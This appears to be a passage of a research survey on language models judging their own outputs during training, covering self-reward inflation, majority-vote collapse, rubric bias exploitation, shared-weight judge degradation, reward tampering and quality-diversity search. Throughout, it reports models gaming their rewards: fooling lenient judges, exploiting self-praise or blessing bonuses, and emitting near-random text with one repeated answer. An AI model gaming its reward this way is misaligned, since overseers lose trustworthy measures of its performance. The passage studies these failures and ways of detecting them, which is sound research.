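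FPR can't exceed 1 and FNR can't fall below 0, so the gap can never exceed 1 − *a*. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so if a model is right 90 per cent of the time, the judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but if the gap and *a* are measured at the same point in training, the bound follows from arithmetic and no experiment could break it. Zhou's tests use accuracy from before training, and that version could fail if training made the model less accurate.

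The starting rates also suggest why the model learned so little mathematics from the verdicts. Although the judge favoured correct answers by 0.964 − 0.651 = 0.313, so that one might expect accuracy to rise slowly, training compared an accepted answer with a rejected one, and most answers of both kinds were wrong. If the test-set rates also held for the training questions, and answers to the same question were independent, the pairs would break down as follows.

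| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 70% |
| Correct | Wrong | 27% |
| Wrong | Correct | 2% |
| Correct | Correct | 1% |

In seven out of ten pairs, both answers are wrong, so the pair contains no information about which answer is correct and can only teach the model which kind of wrong answer the judge accepts. The real share is probably higher, because a model that gets a hard question wrong once tends to get it wrong every time.

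Training also made the judge less useful as a filter. At the start of training, keeping only the accepted answers would have raised accuracy from 21 to 28 per cent. Zhou gives the full rates after training for only one run, in which the judge accepted 96.5 per cent of correct answers and 90.6 per cent of wrong ones. Filtering at those rates would raise accuracy from 20 to only 21 per cent.

### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

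Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's usual reasoning mode and requiring a final answer and a brief trace in a fixed format. The judge also had little room to reason, since its score and short explanation had to fit within 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The gap was much smaller when the model could work through a problem before answering, as models in everyday use normally do. The table gives the accuracy before training, and the gap and false-positive rate after it.

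| Model and task | Accuracy | Ceiling on gap | Gap | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| 4 billion parameters, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4 billion parameters, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not given |

In the runs with step-by-step reasoning (*chain of thought*), accuracy before training was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap was between 0.086 and 0.125. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct, so there was no inflation.

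In the third row, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because the model made few mistakes. The large gap might therefore return on harder questions. Zhou found a gap of only 0.086 on difficult competition problems, where the model reasoned at length and was right 64 per cent of the time, but that test came before any training. No run tested the full loop with reasoning on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

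Inflation is a common outcome of this loop but not a certain one, and it varies between models and between runs of the same model. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which was a much stricter judge of its own work from the start, showed a weaker version of the effect. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters went through the loop in five runs that differed only in their random seed. Acceptance rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of them, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two.

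In the three inflated Gemma runs, the answers grew longer, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14 per cent to at least 40 per cent. The Qwen answers that fooled the judge had become shorter, so a rule against long answers might have caught the problem in Gemma but not in Qwen.

None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, and current frontier systems are far more capable. Their results would depend on how often they are wrong on the tasks in the loop and how many of those mistakes they accept, neither of which Zhou's experiments measure.

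### Rewarding agreement

A model can also grade its own solutions without reading them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it. Because the reward depends only on agreement between final answers, a solution gains nothing by being more persuasive.

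On two of the three training sets, the method raised the model's best accuracy on unseen competition problems to roughly double the starting level, matching training with the correct answers. On DAPO, a larger set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose at a similar pace, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy from training with the correct answers kept improving.

Training on the majority vote can help a model even when the vote is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that Zuo and colleagues (2025) found only 37 per cent of majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92 per cent of rewards were. Suppose that three of ten answers are 12, two are 15, which is correct, and the other five are all wrong and all different. The majority label is 12, so the three answers that match it wrongly earn a reward and the two correct ones wrongly earn nothing. The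 other five rightly earn nothing, so half the rewards are correct. If training then changes all ten answers to 12, every reward is wrong even though the answers agree perfectly.

In another experiment in the survey, by He and colleagues (2026), the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 over about 260 steps while the model's self-assigned reward kept rising. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that answers converged much faster under majority voting than under training with correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

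Sharpening explains part of this. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on any one question, training for agreement with the majority pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that Lin and colleagues (2026) found that three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and gained it for only 0.7 per cent. Average accuracy still held steady or rose, because the models had become more reliable on problems that they could already solve.

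But the final collapse went beyond sharpening. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell just as the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. The model began writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earned the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that, after 846 training steps, answered "0" both to a question about dissolving sugar and to one about a turning wheel. The model derived the right answers in its working, 68.4 grams and a formula for the wheel's maximum speed, but discarded them and received full reward. It abandoned answers it could still derive for one that was easier to agree on, whereas sharpening would have made its favourite answers more common.

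A judge that read each answer would probably reject a speed of zero for the wheel, so this exploit threatens the loops that Yuan and colleagues or Zhou studied less. A single convincing mistake could fool such a judge, though it couldn't sway a majority vote.

The early gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B after self-training also do not, by themselves, prove that its self-assigned rewards were informative. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues (2026) improved the same model by 21.4 points on a standard mathematics test with *random* rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may already have seen the test, since Wu and colleagues (2026) found that it could complete more than half of the problems from their opening portions. Llama and another model family gained little or nothing from random rewards.

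Newer methods delay the collapse. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that compares answers across related questions and another, TTRL-Guard, that intervenes when correct answers appear to be disappearing from the vote. The rewards still come from the model's own answers, so they can't guarantee correctness. In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026), two label-free methods averaged 18.5 and 18.4 per cent over eight tests with one base model, against 22.0 per cent for training on checked answers. With another base model they averaged 27.4 and 27.1 per cent, against 34.1. Most of the shortfall was in mathematics.

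Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks. Finding that peak requires an outside measurement, as it does when training against a reward model. Here a small set of problems with correct answers is enough.

### How soon training finds a judge's bias

Zhou's experiments show that a generator can find its judge's weaknesses, but not which ones it will find first. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases and tracked when training began to exploit them. This took between 68 and 478 training steps, the range Gupta and Joshi cite.

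The generator was Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and two separate copies of a 27-billion-parameter model did the judging. One scored each answer against a list of criteria. The other looked only for a chosen feature, such as praise of the answer by the answer itself. The generator's reward was

criteria score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

Because the researchers knew both parts of the reward, they could see when the generator's gains began to come from the bonus instead of from better answers. They set the start of exploitation at the step where the bonus had raised the total reward clearly above the criteria score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. That step depended on the thresholds they chose, so they tried twelve combinations and used the most frequent result.

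They tested four biases on two tasks: following detailed instructions and answering health questions. Each cell gives the step at which exploitation began, followed by an odds ratio.

| Feature that the judge rewards | Instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Phrases of blessing | not exploited | 68 (1.02) |
| A fixed layout | 301 (0.86) | not exploited |
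| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. For self-praise the ratio was a little over 0.5, so the odds of finding it in a successful answer were about half those in an unsuccessful one.

Within each task, training exploited the features with higher ratios sooner. This is probably because ordinary learning reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a feature that often accompanies success becomes more common even without the bonus. The generator then has many chances to receive the bonus. Self-praise had to spread even though the task reward discouraged it. Wang and colleagues think the two unexploited features were too rare for training to find in the time available, so a longer run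 might have found them.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast, with the feature's frequency rising by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed layout, which the generator produced correctly only 66 per cent of the time when asked for it directly, against 95 per cent or more for the other features. The size of the bonus made little difference to how fast exploitation spread once it had begun.

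A bias that takes longer to find is not necessarily less harmful. On a benchmark of health questions, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training on the criteria alone raised this to 47.4. The model scored 44.4 when training added a bonus for particular words and 43.2 when it added one for blessings. With a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, below the untrained model. Self-praise was also the most damaging bias on the instruction task.

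The number of steps depends on the training settings and on one small generator, so it can't be used to predict how long another loop would be safe. The judge was also a different model from the generator, so this experiment didn't test what happens when a model judges itself. The odds ratios suggest that exploitation would start early if such a model favours features already common in its own good answers.

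Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when exploitation began, using only training records. It could see the prompts, answers, total scores and criteria, but not the bonus or the name of the biased feature. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut that might explain the difference, measured how common it was, and narrowed down the step at which it had spread. Records from a thousand steps reveal a trend in features, such as a blessing or a favoured word, that look harmless in a single answer.

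The agent found the exploit in all six runs. The better of its two versions misjudged when the exploit began by an average of 20 steps, and most of that error came from the slow-spreading layout bias. General-purpose coding agents also noticed all six exploits but dated them less accurately, and monitors that examined each step separately missed three. The comparison covered only runs with a single, deliberately added bias that the generator had exploited, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would separate the many overlapping biases of an ordinary judge.

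## What changes when the generator and the judge share weights?

When the generator and the judge share weights, training the generator can also change the judge, so the score can rise because the judge has changed and not only because the answers have. With a frozen judge, the generator can raise its score only by changing its answers.

### Two terms in the gradient

Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes answer *y*, and *R*(*y*) the score that the same model gives it. Both depend on the weights θ. The expected self-reward, summed over all possible answers, is

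*J* = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*).

Training follows the gradient ∇*J*, the direction of weight change that raises *J* fastest. By the product rule,

∇*J* = Σ *R*(*y*) ∇π(*y*) + Σ π(*y*) ∇*R*(*y*).

The left-hand sum, or *answer term*, makes highly scored answers more probable. The right-hand sum, or *judge term*, raises the scores of answers that the model already gives. With a frozen judge, *R* doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so the judge term is zero. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) derives the same split for any system that mixes random sampling with deterministic calculation. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes the first term as reinforcing samples that turned out well and the second as the direct influence of the weights on the result.

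Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and that as judge it accepts all the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones. Its average reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The reward rises to 1.0 if the model learns to write only good answers, but it also rises to 1.0 if the model learns to accept every answer, even though half of them are still bad.

Small steps towards either outcome pay about equally well at first. If *g* is the share of good answers and *f* the false-positive rate, the reward is *g* + (1 − *g*)*f*, so

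change in reward ≈ (1 − *f*) × change in *g* + (1 − *g*) × change in *f*.

Raising the share of good answers by one percentage point adds 0.006 to the reward, and raising the share of bad answers that the judge accepts by one point adds 0.005. But accepting more bad answers also weakens the incentive to produce better ones. Once the judge accepts 90 per cent of bad answers, another point of good answers adds only 0.001, while another point of leniency still adds 0.005.

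A model that is usually wrong starts from a worse position. At the rates Zhou measured before training, when the model was right 21 per cent of the time, a one-point increase in accuracy would add 0.003, while a one-point increase in leniency would add 0.008. The formula doesn't account for how easily an update can change each quantity, which depends on the network.

### Blocking the judge term

Most reinforcement learning updates omit the judge term by treating the reward as a fixed number, an operation called a *stop-gradient*. A developer can still include the term by accident. If the judge writes its verdict as text, and training reinforces the whole exchange whenever the verdict is "yes", the model also learns to say yes when judging.

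Omitting the judge term removes the pressure on the judge, but the judge still moves. If an update changes the weights by Δθ, the judge's score for a text *y* changes by approximately

∇*R*(*y*) · Δθ,

which multiplies the change in each weight by the score's sensitivity to that weight and adds up the results. For the judge to stay still, this sum would have to be zero for every text. When both roles run through the same layers, that would be a remarkable coincidence.

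When the generator and the judge share weights, a single weight could make the model more likely both to write confident openings and to accept them. If essays with confident openings score well, the update raises this weight to make such openings more probable. The judge then scores them higher, and the next update raises the weight again. The judge becomes more lenient towards confident openings even though no term in the update rewards leniency. If raising the weight instead made the judge less likely to accept confident openings, the same update would make the judge stricter, which would slow the process.

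A change in the judge's scores isn't necessarily harmful. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) measure score changes separately from any loss of ability to rank good outputs above bad ones. They train with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several outputs for one prompt and reinforces each according to how far its score lies above the group's average. Adding a constant to every score raises the average by the same amount, so it is as harmless here as it is in selection, and only a change in the outputs' scores relative to one another can do damage.

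### Always-yes collapse

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied shared weights in a language model. They trained Command R7B, a model from the company Cohere, to follow instructions that contain several requirements. Before training, another model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The judge answered each question separately, and in the simplest version the reward was the share of questions it answered with yes:

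*R*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*K*) Σ ρ(*x*, *y*, *c*ₖ).

Here *K* is the number of checklist items, and ρ is 1 if the judge decides that response *y* to prompt *x* satisfies item *c*ₖ, and 0 otherwise. If a prompt specifies a length, a format and a forbidden word, a response that has the right length and format but contains the forbidden word earns 2/3.

A checklist reduces the effect of random mistakes. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average over *K* items is at most 1/(4*K*), so longer lists give steadier scores. General leniency doesn't average out. If a judge accepts every met requirement and 40 per cent of unmet ones, a response that meets half its requirements scores 0.7 on average, whether the list has four items or forty.

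Dash and colleagues use the term *always-yes collapse* for when the judge outputs yes for almost every item, whatever the response. They attribute it to *correlated priors* and *gradient coupling*. Correlated priors means that the judge starts with the generator's learned tendencies, so it may be most overconfident about the responses that the generator writes most easily. Gradient coupling means that training can raise the shared objective by improving the responses or by making the judge more lenient, and nothing in the objective favours better responses. A frozen copy of the generator would also have correlated priors, but gradient coupling requires shared weights.

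Dash and colleagues first trained the shared model without safeguards. They tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as length limits and forbidden words. The score fell from 73.9 per cent to 55.1 per cent by step 400, a drop they describe as consistent with always-yes collapse.

They did not have the changed judge score a fixed set of old responses, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from leniency. A judge that accepted everything would not explain the fall, because it would give all responses to a prompt the same reward. GRPO, which they also used, would then have nothing to reinforce, so learning should stop instead of going backwards. For much of the run, the judge probably still distinguished between responses and preferred worse ones. The training also had no KL penalty.

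In another run, the original model served as a separate, fixed judge. After 200 steps, the generator scored 73.83 per cent, almost the same as at the start. The fixed judge was too weak to improve the generator, but it did no measurable harm. This suggests that sharing weights caused much of the damage in the unprotected run, although the two runs were not matched and differed in length. When Dash and colleagues added labelled examples and a penalty on doubtful approvals, the shared model improved slightly instead of collapsing.

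### A matched comparison in image generators

Chen and Pan designed an experiment to separate exploitation from rewriting. They used Scale-RAE, a model with about 3.9 billion parameters that can both generate and interpret images. Its language component served as a *semantic* judge, which read the model's internal representation of a finished image. The score was the strength of the judge's "Yes" response when prompted with whether the image matched the prompt.

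For comparison, a *denoising* judge added noise to the image and tested how accurately the model could remove it. This measures the model's confidence in the image without any explicit judgment about the prompt. Each type of judge had a shared and a frozen version, for four combinations in total.

All four combinations trained the same *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to a fixed network, so the generator had equal capacity to learn in each. A shared judge scored with the adapters as they changed, and a frozen judge scored without them. Chen and Pan applied a stop-gradient to the reward throughout, so the judge term was absent and a shared judge could change only as a side effect of training the generator.

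They trained each combination five times, for 2,000 steps each, and tested the results on two standard prompt sets. GenEval mainly checks whether the right objects appear, and DPG-Bench breaks each prompt into many separate claims. The table shows the change in score from the original model, in points out of 100, and the variety among images for the same prompt, relative to a value of 1 for the original model.

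| Judge | Weights | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | frozen | −0.3 | not given | 0.60 |
| Denoising | shared | −0.2 | not given | 0.56 |

The frozen semantic judge alone lowered the score by 7.6 points, so exploitation accounts for most of the decline on GenEval. The images remained coherent but no longer matched their prompts. In one, a cat that had been facing a window turned towards the viewer, and in another a white truck became a van.

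Three human raters compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. Excluding undecided judgments, they thought the original model's images matched the prompt better in 68 per cent of comparisons with the model trained against the frozen judge, and in 74 per cent of comparisons with the model trained against the shared judge. They showed no detectable preference in how well the images were drawn.

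The new images were also not especially unusual according to the original model's probabilities. A penalty on unusual outputs, which helped against some reward models, would therefore have been small for these images.

The denoising judge made the images less varied but hardly affected GenEval scores, whether or not it shared weights with the generator. Sharing weights is therefore not enough to cause this failure, which also depends on what the judge measures.

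### Evidence that the judge itself changed

Sharing weights with the semantic judge lowered the GenEval score by another 1.8 points. This drop alone is weak evidence of rewriting, because comparable trained models in the study had standard errors of about one point. Chen and Pan rely on two other measurements.

One measure compares the judge's scores with those of an outside panel of three published image-scoring models that share no weights with the generator. Chen and Pan subtracted the change in the panel's average score from the change in the judge's, both measured in standard deviations. The difference was between 4.85 and 6.51 in the five runs with a shared judge, and between 1.93 and 2.99 in the five with a frozen one. If sharing made no difference, the chance that every shared run would have a larger difference than every frozen run would be 1 in 252. However, a shared judge that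 merely added a constant to every score would also widen the difference, without doing any harm.

The other measurement rules out this explanation. Before training, Chen and Pan assembled a probe of 300 prompts, each with one image that matched the prompt and one bad image. They had the judge score these same images at each saved stage of training. The scores give an *AUC*, the probability that the judge scores the good image above the bad one. Guessing gives 0.5.

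The frozen judge's AUC necessarily stayed at 0.812. The shared judge's AUC fell to a median of 0.630, with a range of 0.610 to 0.669 across runs. At the median, it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. It became worse even at telling good images from noisy ones, with an AUC of 0.662. The shared judge therefore became worse at telling images apart as well as more lenient, since adding a constant to all scores would not change the AUC.

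Further runs measured the damage using the outside panel's scores instead of the judge's own. The panel's average score fell by 0.58 with a frozen judge, 0.83 with a judge whose weights followed the generator's at a delay, and 1.19 with a shared judge, so the harm increased as the judge tracked the generator more closely. Sharing doubled the loss on this measure but added only about a quarter on GenEval. The experiments therefore support the existence of extra damage better than any estimate of its size.

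### A frozen judge goes out of date

Freezing the judge prevents rewriting, but it doesn't keep the judge useful. Chen and Pan measured how closely the frozen judge's ranking of the generator's current images agreed with the outside panel's ranking. The rank correlation (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) fell from 0.76 at the start of training to 0.18 by the end. They call this decline *staleness*.

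The same judge kept its AUC of 0.812 on the fixed probe of old images but was nearly useless on the new ones, so a test set assembled before training can't establish that a judge will remain reliable for the rest of the run. Some of the decline may have a benign cause. If training makes the images more similar in quality, even small scoring errors can change their ranking.

Chen and Pan tried updating the judge periodically, over five rounds of 2,000 steps. After each round, they trained the judge on the generator's current images, using the judge's own verdicts as labels, and froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each update and then decayed. The peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

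Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation instead shrank from round to round when a separate gold model labelled the new answers. The two experiments differ in many respects, but together they suggest that the source of the labels matters more than how recent they are. Self-labelling helped at first, perhaps by adjusting the judge to the new kind of image, but it could not show which of the judge's verdicts were wrong.

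### From images to text

The argument about side effects applies to any network whose updates reach the judge, and the judge in the image experiment was a language model. The experiment therefore shows that updates can rewrite a judge without a judge term, and can destroy much of its ability to rank. Chen and Pan tested only image generators, so the experiment doesn't show how large or common the effect is in text.

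Even among image generators, the evidence for rewriting comes from one model. Chen and Pan also trained Show-o2, which has a different architecture, and its GenEval score fell by 3.6 points. But they froze its judge after the first 250 steps, so this result mainly repeats the finding about exploitation.

Text models might be more or less vulnerable. A text model produces both its answers and its verdicts as sequences of words, which could tie the two roles more closely. But a text judge can reason through an answer before giving a verdict, while the image judge produced a single number.

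Results from existing text experiments differ on how much it matters that training also changes the judge. In Zhou's loop, the saved starting judge accepted almost as large a share of the trained model's wrong answers as the updated judge did. Nearly all of the inflation therefore seems to have come from exploitation, although the two samples differed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their judge had changed, but it left more comparisons undecided instead of approving more. The unprotected run in *Soft-SVeRL* did far more damage than either, but Dash and colleagues had no fixed probe to separate exploitation from changes in the judge.

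### How rewriting differs from reward tampering

Researchers worried about agents interfering with their own rewards long before models judged themselves. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define *reward tampering* as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. They exclude cases where the agent merely takes advantage of a badly designed reward function. This distinction closely matches the one between rewriting and exploitation.

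Their main example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended task is to collect diamonds. At each step the agent receives

reward = *a* × (diamonds in the area) + *b* × (rocks in the area),

where *a* and *b* are each either +1 or −1. The program starts with the wrong setting, which rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the setting changes to the intended one, *a* = +1 and *b* = −1. The agent can also step on certain squares and flip the two numbers itself. An agent that maximises its total reward will set both to +1 and collect everything. One diamond and two rocks in the area then earn 3 at each step, whereas doing the intended task with the diamond alone would earn 1.

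Tampering and rewriting both raise the reward by changing how the system computes it. The recorded rewards then look like success, and only a measurement from outside the system can reveal the problem.

The two cases differ in how the change comes about. The agent in the grid changes its reward through an action, and it has a reason to because the change brings more reward later. Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental goal*, which requires that the agent can cause an event and that the event increases its reward. In the loops described here, writing an answer does not change the judge. The training procedure changes the judge afterwards by updating the shared weights. Each answer also earns a single reward, and the update gives no credit for higher scores from the next version of the judge.

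Rewriting therefore needs no planning and little capability. Everitt and colleagues thought that the agents of their time mostly couldn't tamper seriously with their rewards, and expected the problem to grow as agents improved. But Chen and Pan observed rewriting in a fairly small image generator whose only action was to produce images.

Training a judge on its own verdicts about the generator's images is closer to tampering, because the generator's behaviour then shapes the judge's training data. Everitt and colleagues count as tampering a similar case, *feedback tampering*, in which an agent influences the data that trains its reward function. Here, though, the generator again has no plan to influence the judge.

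One of the remedies in the tampering literature also has a counterpart here. In *current-RF optimisation* (RF stands for reward function), an agent evaluates every future state *S*ₜ with the reward function it has now, at time *k*. It maximises

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ),

where Θ stands for the settings of the reward function, such as *a* and *b* in the grid. Changing the settings later no longer brings in extra reward. Such an agent might still protect its current settings, so that its future actions keep serving them. In the grid, it would avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that if the agent also plans as though its settings will never change, then under certain assumptions it has no incentive to influence them at all. It neither avoids the user nor flips the numbers, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

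A stop-gradient works in a similar way, because each update takes the judge's current scores as given. But both methods remove only the incentive to change the reward function, which can still change. This is an advantage in the grid, where the user can correct a wrong setting, but in a network with shared weights, every update to the generator can also change the judge. The fall in AUC from 0.812 to 0.630 happened with the stop-gradient in place.

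## What goes wrong when the model also scores diversity?

A search guided only by a quality score tends to end with many versions of the same thing. In one experiment, Bradley and colleagues had a program keep the 100 opinion pieces about vegetables that a judge scored highest, and use them as examples for writing new ones. Towards the end of the search, nearly every new piece began with "I don't like".

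People who want ideas for a story or a design usually prefer a range of good options. *Quality-diversity search* looks for the best candidate of each kind, so it needs a way to judge what kind each candidate is and how good it is. If a model makes both judgements, the search can exploit the model's mistakes in either.

### How the search fills its archive

*MAP-Elites*, a widely used form of quality-diversity search, is the method behind the story archive described earlier. It repeatedly alters a stored candidate, measures the quality and traits of the result, and stores it if the cell for those traits is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

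The usual measure of success is the *QD score*, the sum of the best quality scores in all the cells. It rises when the search fills an empty cell or finds a better solution for a filled one.

Bradley and colleagues used language models both to alter the candidates and to measure them. The generator, a 13-billion-parameter model, was prompted with three example texts and wrote a fourth. The researchers wrote the first examples by hand and took later ones from the archive. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, which they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its yes-or-no probabilities gave each text a quality score from 0 to 1, and its probabilities for labels such as "positive" and "negative" placed the text along an axis.

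These probabilities don't rise evenly with the trait they represent, because the judge gives most texts a probability near 0 or 1. The researchers therefore used cells of very uneven width. Of the 20 cells on an axis, 14 covered probabilities below 0.05 or above 0.95, while the two middle cells covered 0.2 to 0.8. Uneven cells worked better than equal ones for opinions, but equal cells gave a higher QD score on the axis from horror to romance.

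Because the cells at the ends of the axis are narrow, a text that the judge rates 99.7 per cent likely to be positive goes into a different cell from one rated 98.7 per cent likely, although the first may be no more positive. Some of the diversity in the archive may therefore be variation in the judge's confidence.

### What human readers thought

The archive search got a clearly higher QD score from the judge than four simpler methods on every opinion and story task. Six people, all researchers on the project or their colleagues, then read samples without knowing which method had produced them. Two of them read each text, rated it from 1 to 5, and put it in one of three categories, such as positive, negative or neutral. The human QD score is the sum of the average ratings in each category the readers found, divided by the maximum of 15.

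| Method | Opinions | Stories by genre | Stories by ending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive search | 0.617 | 0.767 | 0.933 | 0.772 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.767 |
| Same prompt, examples shuffled | 0.728 | 0.861 | 0.500 | 0.696 |
| Search for quality only | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.650 |

On average, the archive search did barely better than reusing one fixed prompt, and its texts were rated slightly lower (3.90 against 4.13). It did much worse on opinions and much better on story endings. The fixed prompt contained one positive, one negative and one neutral opinion, and the generator sometimes copied whole passages from them, which may help to explain the fixed prompt's perfect score on opinions. Each task's figure comes from only five texts, so none of these differences is reliable.

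When sorting texts into categories, the judge agreed with an individual reader 73 per cent of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same non-neutral category, the judge agreed with them 95 per cent of the time. This check merged the 20 cells into three groups, so it doesn't show whether people could tell neighbouring cells apart.

Human ratings generally rose with the judge's quality score, but the correlation disappeared for scores between 0.995 and 1. This matters because the search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate in each cell, which pushes candidates into this range. Some weakening is normal in such a narrow range, but Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had also found wording that the judge overrated. They suggest using several different models as judges.

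In two other comparisons, the judge's QD score and the human ratings gave quite different results. When the search began without the hand-written examples, the judge's score fell slightly or not at all, but the human score fell from 0.772 to 0.383. Some of the stored opinions repeated phrases from the prompt, such as "Here is a random opinion piece". When the researchers enlarged the generator from 13 to 70 billion parameters, the judge's score for stories by genre fell, while the average human rating rose from 3.43 to 4.03.

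An *embedding model*, a cruder judge, did even worse. It turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Bradley and colleagues used one to score each opinion by its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the highest-scoring texts came to resemble the phrase itself. In four matched comparisons, human QD scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.50 with this judge and from 0.35 to 0.83 with the language model, which did better in every comparison.

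### GPT-4 in both roles

In the opinion and story experiments, the generator and the judge were separate but closely related models. In a poetry experiment, GPT-4 took both roles, so it judged its own work. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres and five tones. At each step, GPT-4 rewrote a stored poem in a different genre and tone, rated the result from 1 to 10, and chose the closest genre and tone from a list.

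After 200 steps, the QD score was 130 out of a possible 250. Asking for 200 separate poems gave 76, and rewriting the same starting poem each time gave 99. But when the prompts named a genre and tone chosen at random, writing new poems did about as well as rewriting stored ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from specifying the genre and tone.

All these scores come from GPT-4, because the human study covered only opinions and stories. Its repeated ratings of the same poem differed by at most one point, which is evidence of consistency, but it could be making the same mistake each time.

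A smaller experiment on code, also with GPT-4 in both roles, can be checked without relying on GPT-4's judgements. The task was to write a sorting program, and the archive's axes were readability and type of efficiency. By GPT-4's scores, the archive search did only slightly better than asking for new programs each time (47 against 43 out of 90), and both methods filled six of the nine cells. Their programs also passed the tests about equally often (77 and 78 out of 100). But the archive search produced more variety in sorting methods, which neither axis measured. 53 per cent of its programs used something other than bubble sort, the most common method, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

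### Every cell keeps its luckiest candidate

Suppose a search generates 2,000 candidates and spreads them evenly over 20 cells, 100 to a cell. To isolate the effect of judging errors, assume that all the candidates are equally good and that each score includes an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest score in each cell is, on average, about 2.5σ above the true value, so the QD score, which adds up the 20 highest scores, is about 50σ too high.

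In a random sample of 20 candidates, the errors would mostly cancel out, and the average score would typically be within about 0.2σ of the truth. In the archive, the average error is 2.5σ and varies by only about 0.1σ from run to run. A researcher who repeated the search would get nearly the same inflated result each time, and could easily mistake this consistency for reliability.

If candidates also differ in quality, selection helps somewhat. When quality and error vary equally, each winner is about 1.8σ better than the average candidate but scores 3.5σ higher.

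The inflation also depends on how many candidates a cell receives. If all candidates are equally good, the winner from 1,000 looks 3.2σ too good, compared with 1.5σ for the winner from 10. One kind of story can therefore seem more promising than another only because the generator writes it more often. When Bradley and colleagues used equal cells for opinions, most texts fell into the cells at the two ends. The texts' scores couldn't exceed 1, which limits inflation but also makes good and bad texts harder to separate near the top.

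A lucky score can also block later improvements, because the basic algorithm never rescores a stored candidate. If a story worth 6 out of 10 once received an 8, it keeps its place against a story that is worth 7 and scores 7. The algorithm also keeps using it as an example for new stories.

Scoring the winners a second time would expose errors that change each time the model scores them. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes an extreme case from a search for programs that give meaning to mathematical formulas. When the same model scored the same program repeatedly, its scores covered the entire possible range. The search didn't penalise bad solutions enough when the researchers gave these scores little weight, and it favoured programs that had scored high by chance when they gave them more.

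Scoring a text again doesn't help when the judge overrates it in the same way every time. This consistent error is the more likely problem in the opinion and story experiments, where scores came directly from the model's probabilities and would hardly change the second time.

### Mislabelled candidates fill empty cells

An empty cell accepts any candidate, so a single labelling mistake can fill it. Suppose a generator writes a horror story with a happy ending only once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge mislabels one in 100 of its other stories as that kind. Among 2,000 stories, about 20 will be mislabelled this way, and there is only an 18 per cent chance of at least one real example. The search will almost certainly fill the cell, probably with a mislabelled story.

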